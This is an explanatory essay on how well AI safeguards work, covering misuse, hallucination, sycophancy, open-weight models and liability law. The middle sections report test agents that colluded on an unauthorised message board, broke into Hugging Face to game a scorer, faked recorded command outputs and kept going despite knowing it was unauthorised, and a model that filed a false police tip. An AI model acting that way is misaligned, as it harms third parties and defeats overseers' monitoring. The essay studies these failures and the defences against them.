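Closing an account removes only one of a criminal's or propagandist's tools. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign that had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI could cut off the Russians' access to ChatGPT, but it had no power to close the centre. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for, and that much of what it published was their own research.

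Companies share what they find about misuse because each may see only part of an operation. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for pictures, so none of the three suppliers could see the whole operation from its own records. Anthropic told the other AI companies what it had found, and gave Apple and Google details of how the studio got its apps through their reviews. Nobody has published enough about what recipients do with such warnings to judge how much they help.

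Reports like these show that companies catch some malicious users, but not what share they catch. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable or new. Only one, a case of model copying, involved its Fable or Mythos models. This may be because the stronger safeguards on those models worked, because fewer people had access to the models, or because Anthropic missed other misuse.

### Labels on AI-made media

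Once an image or recording has left the chatbot, the developer's remaining safeguard is whatever mark it added beforehand. One such mark is a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. Developers can also attach a signed record of how the file was made, which a social network can turn into a visible label.

A missing mark doesn't prove that content was made without AI, because many tools don't add one, and ordinary editing or copying may remove it. A label also helps only when the harm depends on deception. The sexualised images that users made with Grok harmed the people in them whether or not viewers knew the images were fake. In written fraud, a label may not arouse suspicion, because honest directors also use chatbots to write emails. A clerk who learned that AI had written an email requesting a payment in a director's name would have little reason to withhold the money.

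### The price of a refusal

A developer could prevent most misuse of a chatbot by making it refuse nearly everything, but this would also block most legitimate use. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. A restriction may reduce legitimate use more than misuse, especially if criminals keep trying to get around it when honest users would give up.

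Anderljung and Hazell think that developers or governments should restrict an AI capability when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to restrict it. Help with biological weapons meets these conditions fairly well. The potential harm is enormous, and Anthropic's classifiers suggest that a company can block most of the worst requests while refusing very few others. The ability to write business emails doesn't meet the last condition, because fraudulent emails look like honest ones.

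They also suggest looking at every step that a misuse requires, a sequence they call the Misuse Chain. A restriction on a later step, such as a bank's check on an unusual payment, may not affect honest chatbot users at all. They think society will also need some restrictions on things other than AI, since releasing a virus, for example, takes materials and equipment as well as advice.

The trade-off is hardest in research that could either help or harm people. One scientist used Claude to catalogue the toxins in animal venoms and design new molecules from them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and antidepressants, and Anthropic did not accuse the scientist of wanting to hurt anyone, but the same work could produce paralysing agents. Anthropic's classifiers let nearly all of it through, as intended, because the company had built them mainly to stop novices from making known weapons.

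Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't allow good uses of such knowledge while preventing bad ones, because it can't reliably identify a user's intent. The company wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted, and it already has a similar programme for people who defend computer networks. Vetting makes sense, but it would have to cover an institution's purposes as well as a person's identity. The chikungunya researchers, for example, were working scientists, and the concern was that a military institute would host their experiments. Vetting could also shut out honest researchers who lack the backing of a well-known institution.

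Developers had usually trained models to answer acceptable requests fully and refuse the rest. For GPT-5, launched in August 2025, OpenAI instead trained the model to give the most helpful answer that stayed within its safety rules, which it called a "safe completion". If someone asks which cleaning products make a poisonous gas, the model can explain what not to mix and what to do after an accident, without giving a recipe. In OpenAI's own tests, answers to ambiguous questions were safer and more helpful than with the older method, and the remaining failures were less serious.

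Training a model to give general answers avoids much of the guesswork about users' intent, because such answers are safe to give to almost anyone. It works best when the danger comes from specific details. But a model trained this way would still write a scam email, because the email contains no dangerous details.

### Models that anyone can download

When a developer releases an open-weight model, most of these safeguards become optional. Users can ignore the usage policy, and the developer has no account to close. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and switch off any classifiers that came with it. If someone finds a new weakness, the developer can release a better version but can't fix the copies people already have.

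A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and independent researchers can examine the model closely. But its release can't be reversed, so the decision whether to release it is the developer's most important safeguard. A sensible test before release would measure what the model can do after a skilled person has removed its refusals. If the result is worrying, the developer can offer the model only through its own servers until outside defences have improved.

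The developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. A jailbreak can't extract instructions for making a particular pathogen from a model that never learned them. The institute cites early evidence that this can work without much damage to useful abilities, but says it remains unclear how precise and effective the method is in practice. The method also suits specialist knowledge, such as virology, better than general skills, because any model that can write a good letter can also write a fraudulent one.

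The remaining defences lie outside the model. According to figures cited by the institute, the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. Safeguards on the closed models therefore give defenders time, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer". If a closed model gained a dangerous ability in January, a model with the same ability might not be available to download until some time between May and September. Defenders could use that time for the software repairs that Shah and colleagues recommend.

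Distillation, in which developers train one model on another model's answers, may shorten the delay. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba, which publishes many of its Qwen models as open-weight, of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another group. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so it has a commercial interest in the accusation. But any company's models can be copied this way, and a copy can acquire much of the original's ability without its classifiers, its account checks or the people who investigate its users.

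### What would count as enough

Shah and colleagues propose that developers make a "safety case" for each model, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of misuse is tolerably low. A developer can show that the model lacks a dangerous ability by testing it on tasks that require similar skills. If the developer can't rule out the ability, it has to show that the safeguards will keep people who would abuse the ability from accessing it.

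A model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons would probably be good enough if outside experts tried and failed to get advice that would help someone make one. The experts would have to know how the safeguards worked, be able to change their methods as they went, and have more time and money than a realistic attacker. The AI Security Institute's published results fall well short of this standard, because its experts succeeded against every system. Seven hours is a serious obstacle for a curious novice, but a small one for a group prepared to spend months on an attack. The same test would also have to cover every other available model with the same ability, including open-weight ones, since the chikungunya platform sent its questions elsewhere.

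Fraud needs a different test. Outside evaluators could open 1,000 accounts with a company's permission but without telling its investigators which accounts were theirs. They would use 50 to simulate scams on invented victims and the other 950 for ordinary work. The company would then have to publish how many of the 50 its investigators found, how long that took, and how many of the 950 they closed by mistake. None of the companies' reports on malicious accounts contains these figures.

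A good score for catching test accounts would matter only if it also meant less harm to victims. To check, banks and police could track losses from the kinds of fraud that AI makes easier, and run surveys to find victims who never reported the crime. If AI companies caught nearly all of the test accounts while losses kept rising, the swindlers would probably have moved to models or methods those companies don't control.

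## How well safeguards against unintended harm work

Chatbots still invent facts and flatter people who need honest advice, and in 2026 AI agents broke into computers that nobody had asked them to touch, partly because developers had trained these models with rewards that encouraged such behaviour. Unintended harm should be easier to prevent than fraud, because a fault stays where it is until someone repairs it, unlike a swindler, who can open a new account after losing one.

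### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a chatbot that doesn't know the right dose of a medicine often gives a number instead of saying so. The researchers asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

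Developers train an LLM in two stages, and both contribute to the problem. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large collection of text. It learns to spell because spelling follows patterns that appear throughout the text, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has hardly seen someone's birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no mistakes.

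During post-training, developers refine the model, partly to remove such errors. But they also want high scores on well-known tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". One of the nine was Humanity's Last Exam, which the UN panel cited as evidence of AI's rapid progress.

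Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer the same 60 correctly, and their guesses on the other 40 would be right one time in five. The first model answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets eight more right and scores 68, so it ranks higher even though it has made 32 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues want testers to state a confidence threshold with each question and penalise wrong answers accordingly. If the threshold is t, a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" gets nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with probability p of being right can expect p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, points from answering. That is above zero only when p is above 75%, so less certain guesses no longer raise the expected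 score. In the example, the bold model would score 60 + 8 − 96, or −28, while the cautious one would still score 60.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A threshold of 50% would be enough for a pub quiz, but a hospital might want 99% for a drug dose, which would make the penalty for a wrong answer 99 points. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold so that a model can adapt to it. They also want it included in the main tests on which companies compete, because one extra test for hallucination would have little effect while many others reward guessing.

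The paper explains the incentive convincingly, but it doesn't show that a model trained under the new scoring would hallucinate less in use. The remedy also depends on how well a model can estimate its own uncertainty. A model that assigned 99% confidence to a wrong dose would still include it in an answer. A model could also avoid every medical error by refusing every medical question, so a developer that reports a low error rate should also report how often the model answers.

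### Invented cases in court

The rate of hallucination varies with the question, the model and whether the model can look things up. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, but still does so. Even legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Companies have improved their models since then, so these rates are probably too high for the best tools of late 2026.

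Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain AI hallucinations, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, and courts had issued about 90% of them that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from American courts, according to the legal technology company Vaquill.

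Charlotin's database includes a few decisions in which someone alleged the use of AI but the court did not confirm it. It also misses fake citations that nobody noticed, because it covers only those that led to a judicial decision. The count can't show whether models are getting worse, because lawyers are using them more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The count does show that fake citations have persisted even as models have improved.

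Warnings haven't stopped fabricated citations either. In 2023 a New York judge punished two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, which became the best-known example of hallucination in law. Most of the people in Charlotin's database represented themselves, often because they couldn't get a lawyer, and may never have heard of the New York case. But in 2026 a senior crown prosecutor in England also cited an imaginary case, in a dispute before the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, so lawyers can now pick up invented cases without opening a chatbot.

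Lawyers can check whether a case exists with free tools from the Free Law Project, where Hicks's article appeared, which compare AI's work with real court records. One American state has also changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. These checks catch invented cases but are less useful against a weak argument that hurts the client without being noticed, which Hicks also lists among AI's mistakes.

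Courts also have an advantage in catching errors, because each party has a strong incentive to look for mistakes in its opponent's filings. Medicine has no opposing party to check a chatbot's answer about a dose, so a comparable mistake is more likely to go unnoticed and may harm the patient before anyone checks it.

### Flattery and emotional reliance

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more sycophantic. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI had trained the model with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from their ratings can learn to agree. The company later concluded that the added reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

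OpenAI acted quickly because its chatbot's flattery was so obvious that users complained in public. Complaints are a poor safeguard against subtler harms, because the people affected may not see a problem. A lonely person who has come to depend on a chatbot may be satisfied with it, and someone with a delusion is unlikely to object when the chatbot agrees.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what percentage of users showed signs of serious distress and how much better a new version of GPT-5 responded to them. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports that the company's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. The table uses that figure to convert the percentages of users into numbers of people.

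| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Acceptable answers in automated tests, old and new GPT-5 | Clinicians' comparison of new GPT-5 with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27%, then 92% | 39% fewer undesired answers |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77%, then 91% | 52% fewer |
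| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50%, then 97% | 42% fewer |

The first columns don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic. The estimates are also rough. OpenAI points out that searching for such rare conversations will produce false alarms, and some people appear in more than one row. Even if the true numbers were a tenth as large, a small change in how the model responds would affect tens of thousands of vulnerable people every week.

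OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory answers in real use had fallen by 65% to 80%. It drew the automated tests from deliberately difficult conversations, so a score of 91% does not mean that 9% of suicidal users get a bad answer. The clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated tests showed in all three areas, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than with the earlier GPT-5. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable, when random judgments would have agreed half the time.

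All these results come from OpenAI, which made the changes, and they measure the model's answers rather than what happened to the people who read them. A suicidal person may ignore even a well-worded reply. OpenAI also warned that its later measurements might not be comparable with these, which would make progress hard to track. There has been little independent evidence since then, and the UN panel's figure of harmful responses in 9% of interactions doesn't show whether OpenAI's changes worked.

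OpenAI corrected the omission that let the 2025 update through by adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. Such tests can prevent harm if a bad result stops the release, as one did for GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, though that result concerned deception rather than flattery.

### Agents that would not give up

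The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks turned out to be impossible. The agents rarely gave up on them. Of the tasks they discussed with one another during the incident, 93% came from those 198. The agents were in a similar position to a model taking a quiz that gives no credit for "I don't know", except that they had tools.

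METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The report attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release.

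METR and OpenAI describe the agents' motive a little differently. METR found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions online. If OpenAI is right, better protection for the answers would remove much of the reason to attack, but on METR's account the agents would still have had one. The attack gained them nothing in either case, because they already had a way to produce the codes they needed. They wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got the codes.

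Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on anyway. At least one refused to take part. Training probably made the problem worse. OpenAI later found that cheating became more common during one of the model's training runs and was sometimes rewarded.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, as OpenAI's technical report and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe.

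| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The people who led the July response did not understand what this meant |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity caused an outage, and staff found that someone had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
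| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, about the safety of its own data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to the agents | OpenAI stopped the test and connected the agents to the break-in |

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the discovery. The break-in began on 11 July, so OpenAI took more than a week to find out that its own agents were responsible, and Hugging Face had noticed an intruder before then. The monitoring partly worked, since it raised alerts in June and early July, but the alerts did not lead to a decision. One team had seen the message board and another group handled the outage, but nobody connected the two in time.

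OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure everything the models could do. It later tried ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI says the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, and that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI got them after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction might still leave seven attackers out of 700, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

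The agents also tried to tamper with the record of what they had done. In more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, an agent had deliberately faked a command's recorded output. All the fakes they saw were small and easy to notice, and they found no successful change to the underlying record for the period they studied. But investigators need records that agents cannot alter, and future agents may be better at tampering.

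Since the break-in, OpenAI has isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted internet access, expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and put one structure in charge of incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for agents trying to escape a test. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping the agent before alerting anyone has a clear advantage over OpenAI's approach in June, because no one has to recognise the danger first.

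### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July, the day before OpenAI's decisive alert, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it landed on a page with a form for witnesses. It claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, though the site gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

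This would have been an ordinary hallucination in a chat window, but it became a false statement to the police because the model could fill in a form on a live website.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not mentioned forms. A list of forbidden actions is likely to be incomplete, so for a test like this it would have been safer to list what the model was allowed to do, or to let it practise on copies of websites.

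Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the police website's filter treated the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. The safeguard that worked was therefore the police's own, and it worked by luck, since spam filters aren't designed to catch plausible witness accounts.

Anthropic disclosed the incident in a report on 9 October, 83 days after it happened. The police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's report also described Claude models exploiting flaws in outside servers and getting around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

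Disconnecting the models from the internet during testing is probably the most effective safeguard in this section, but an agent that has never used the real internet may behave differently when a customer connects it. Testing on realistic copies of websites would reduce this problem without endangering anyone.

### People who check machines

Many safeguards rely on a person to make the final decision. A pharmacist approves the dose, a lawyer signs the brief, or an engineer decides whether to stop the test. But people who work with a machine that is usually right tend to accept its suggestions even when they have enough information to see that it's wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias.

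Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated suggestions, in a 2023 study. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from about 82% to about 45%. The images were of the same kind in both cases, so experience reduced the bias but did not remove it.

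Reviewers may also become less careful as the model improves. Suppose a chatbot gives five wrong doses in every 1,000 answers and a pharmacist catches three of them, so two reach patients. A better model gives one wrong dose in every 2,000 answers, but the pharmacist, who now rarely sees an error, stops expecting them and catches only one in five. Now 0.4 wrong doses per 1,000 answers reach patients. Patients are much safer than before, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the model. A hospital that assumed the pharmacist still caught 60% of errors would estimate that 0.2 wrong doses per 1,000 answers reach patients, which is half the actual rate.

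To keep reviewers alert, a hospital can have pharmacists work out the dose before they see the chatbot's answer. This prevents the suggestion from influencing the calculation but takes more time. The hospital can also add known errors to the work and record how many the pharmacists catch. Airports do this with security staff by sometimes adding the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag. The method keeps people watchful and measures their performance, but the hospital must remove every planted error before it can reach a patient.

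On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff correctly worked out that agents were using an improvised message board, but judged that it wasn't serious enough to stop the test. This was a different failure from trusting a machine too much. Stopping an expensive experiment takes some confidence, especially for someone who isn't in charge of it. A better rule would be to stop any test automatically when an agent leaves its environment, and to require a senior person to approve a restart in writing. That person would then have to justify continuing the test rather than interrupting it.

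Human reviewers also lack the time to read everything. METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to review, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents will have to do the same every day. People can still check samples and investigate alarms, but they can't be the main safeguard against an agent that acts faster than they can read.

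### Incident reports in aviation and in AI

Airlines became very safe partly by learning from accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. It is independent of the airlines and the aviation regulator, it can demand evidence, and it looks for causes without deciding who is legally liable. NASA runs a separate system where pilots and others can report near misses and their own mistakes in confidence, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

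Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited them, decided which dates and questions they could cover, and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreement excluded assessing whether the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's own investigation was any good. METR accepted computing credits but no payment. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes the removal.

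METR also admits that it depends on good relations with AI companies, a difficulty the NTSB doesn't have. It didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and it says this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its findings. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong forum post about the report, wanted companies to allow "NTSB-level access" or face a law that compels it.

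METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens more across the major AI companies. A near-miss reporting system might have helped even more in this case. If the team that saw the message board in May had filed a report that went automatically to the security staff, the people who handled the July outage would have known what they were dealing with.

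Aviation is in some ways an imperfect model for investigating AI incidents. Plane crashes are obvious, but the Philadelphia police did not know that an AI had written to them until Anthropic found out. AI companies therefore need to search their own records for incidents as well as wait for reports. NTSB investigations often take a year or more, by which time an AI company may have replaced the model involved several times. METR published its findings about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which is a better pace for AI. AI investigators also have to withhold some details that would help attackers, whereas aviation investigators can usually describe a faulty engine part in full.

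Reporting rules also have to cover unreleased models, or regulators could miss incidents that happen during internal testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the breach.

### Tests these safeguards would have to pass

To measure hallucination, a developer could have pharmacists check its model's answers at several confidence thresholds, then publish how often the model answered, how often it was wrong and how dangerous the errors were. Whether the results were good enough would depend on what patients would otherwise do. An error rate that is unacceptable compared with a pharmacist's might still be an improvement on searching web forums.

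To know whether a safeguard helps people in distress, a company needs evidence about how those people fare. If it is unsure about a change, it could introduce the change for a random half of its users first. Independent researchers could then follow volunteers from both groups for several months and compare their health, sleep and contact with friends. If the model's answers improved but the users' lives didn't, the quality of the answers would be the wrong measure of whether the safeguard works.

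Outside evaluators could run drills for agents by staging a harmless escape inside a closed copy of the company's network. They would get approval from a few senior people but would not warn the staff who watch for escapes. They would record how long it took a person or an automatic system to stop every agent. They should also stage smaller incidents, such as an unexpected form submission, because a monitor that detects only dramatic escapes would miss the next false tip.

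The drill's time limit should be based on how fast real agents work. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, so the company had less than three days to stop them. The alert that led the company to them came after eleven days. A company would pass the drill if it stopped the simulated agents well before real ones could do damage. It would have to repeat the drill for each new model, since faster agents would leave it less time.

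## How the law treats each kind of harm, and how late it came

A company that fails such a drill has broken no law unless a rule requires it to pass. If its agents or chatbots then hurt somebody, whether it must pay damages usually depends on how much it was at fault.

Intention is the hardest kind of fault to prove, although it covers more than a wish to do harm. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes a standard summary of American injury law under which people count as intending a result if they knew it was "substantially certain" to follow. A developer whose chatbot answers a billion questions a day could meet that test, because it can be practically certain that some answers will hurt someone. So could every carmaker that can predict crashes. American courts mostly avoid calling this intention by asking whether the defendant knew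 that a particular person or small group would suffer.

Many American states let juries add punitive damages for recklessness, so a reckless developer can owe millions of dollars more than a careless one.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. Suppose that each year, software to check doses would cost a developer $3 million and prevent 40 injuries, each costing the patient $200,000. The injuries total $8 million, so a developer that leaves the software out is negligent. If the software cost $20 million, leaving it out would not be negligent, and the 40 patients would get no compensation.

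Under strict liability for a defective product, the developer would owe those patients $8 million even if it had been careful. It still wouldn't buy the $20 million software, because compensation is cheaper, but the patients would no longer bear the cost. American courts apply strict liability most fully to manufacturing faults, such as a bad batch of pills. For design faults, many courts ask whether a safer design was practical, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was negligent. A chatbot's wrong dose is probably a design fault, since every copy of the model shares it.

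### Risky agents without intentions

Some laws apply only to people with a particular state of mind. In American defamation law, for example, a public figure who sues has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Ayres and Balkin, who teach law at Yale, worry that if courts look for such a state of mind in an AI program and find none, nobody will be liable for what it does.

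They propose two remedies. Courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a person would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use the program should instead have to take reasonable care. If the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of a trustee, replacing the person with AI should not lower the standard.

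They argue that the law considers people's state of mind mainly to protect their freedom. Someone who could go to prison for an honest mistake might be afraid to speak at all. A program has no liberty to lose and can't be frightened into silence, so this reason for leniency doesn't apply to it.

The patient's wrong dose fits this proposal well. Ayres and Balkin would require developers to choose training data carefully, filter and test the model, keep it up to date and warn users about its weaknesses. A warning would not excuse a careless design. The patient could win without showing that anyone at the company knew about the error, but would still need the developer's test records to show what a careful company would have caught.

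Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a real case similar to this example. The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI after she died, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. They argue that the chatbot was effectively practising medicine without a licence. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the court could ask whether a reasonable company would have let its chatbot write that schedule, without having to decide whether software can practise medicine.

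A reasonable-care standard doesn't always help the victim, however. Ayres and Balkin discuss the case of Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and Walters had not shown negligence. Ayres and Balkin would give the warnings less weight, but Walters would still have needed evidence that ChatGPT was carelessly designed.

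Ayres and Balkin's proposal is harder to apply to the fraudulent email. It holds designers responsible for foreseeable misuse, and fraud is easy to foresee. But a developer only has to reduce the risk to a reasonable extent, and it can't recognise a single polite email as fraud. Its defence would be much weaker if it had ignored an account that requested hundreds of them. So the proposal would rarely make the developer pay for a single fraud, but it would give the developer a reason to investigate accounts.

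OpenAI made a similar argument when a woman sued the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This argument is strong unless the user has described the plan to the chatbot.

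Ayres and Balkin limited their claim about intentions to the programs of 2024, and AI agents have since planned a break-in. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) list factors that would help a court decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. The law firm Jones Walker explains that their approach separates whether a system is a legal person from who is responsible for it. A court could therefore find that an agent acted on purpose and still hold its developer liable.

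A right to sue over harm done by an AI agent is useful only if there is someone to sue. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question or replace. Some AI agents have no identifiable human behind them. OpenAI was easy to find after the Hugging Face break-in, but the owner of an open-weight agent running on a rented computer may not be. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers design agents to obey the law, which would be more useful in such cases than a right to sue.

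### Objective, effect and foreseeable misuse

Most new AI laws already put little weight on intent.

| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Role of intent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: original bans | In force since February 2025 | For manipulation, either a harmful objective or a harmful effect is enough |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | None; developers of the most capable models must reduce risks from both misuse and loss of control |
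| EU Product Liability Directive (revised) | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | None |
| US Take It Down Act | Criminal offences since May 2025, removal duty for platforms since May 2026 | Publishers must act knowingly; platforms must remove images whatever anyone intended |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None for the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents |
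| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | None for the duties on companion chatbots |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | None for the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents |

The AI Act mostly uses the word "intended" to describe a product's purpose. Developers of high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, must assess the risks of the intended purpose and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse covers any use outside that purpose that people's ordinary behaviour makes likely. A nurse who uses a scheduling tool to decide which patient is sickest might be misusing it in this sense without meaning any harm.

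The developer chooses the intended purpose, which leaves a gap in the high-risk rules. If a company sells a chatbot for general use and says it isn't for medical decisions, the rules probably won't apply when a patient asks it about a dose. They could apply to a hospital that turns the same chatbot into a medical tool. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

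The revised Product Liability Directive should help the patient sooner. It covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and a judge can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the judge can presume one once the patient shows that it is likely. These rules help when only the developer holds the test records. The clerk's employer would get nothing, because the directive compensates only individuals and doesn't cover purely financial losses.

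SB 53 wouldn't help either of them. It applies to the largest developers and defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, though companies there will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Both laws deal with malicious and unintended catastrophes together.

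The EU has put more pressure on companies whose platforms carry fraud. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that Meta had probably done too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures. The Commission had to show only that Meta had not properly assessed and reduced the risk, not that it wanted the scams. That risk remained largely unchanged over four annual reports. The investigation began in April 2024, so even this preliminary result took more than two and a half years.

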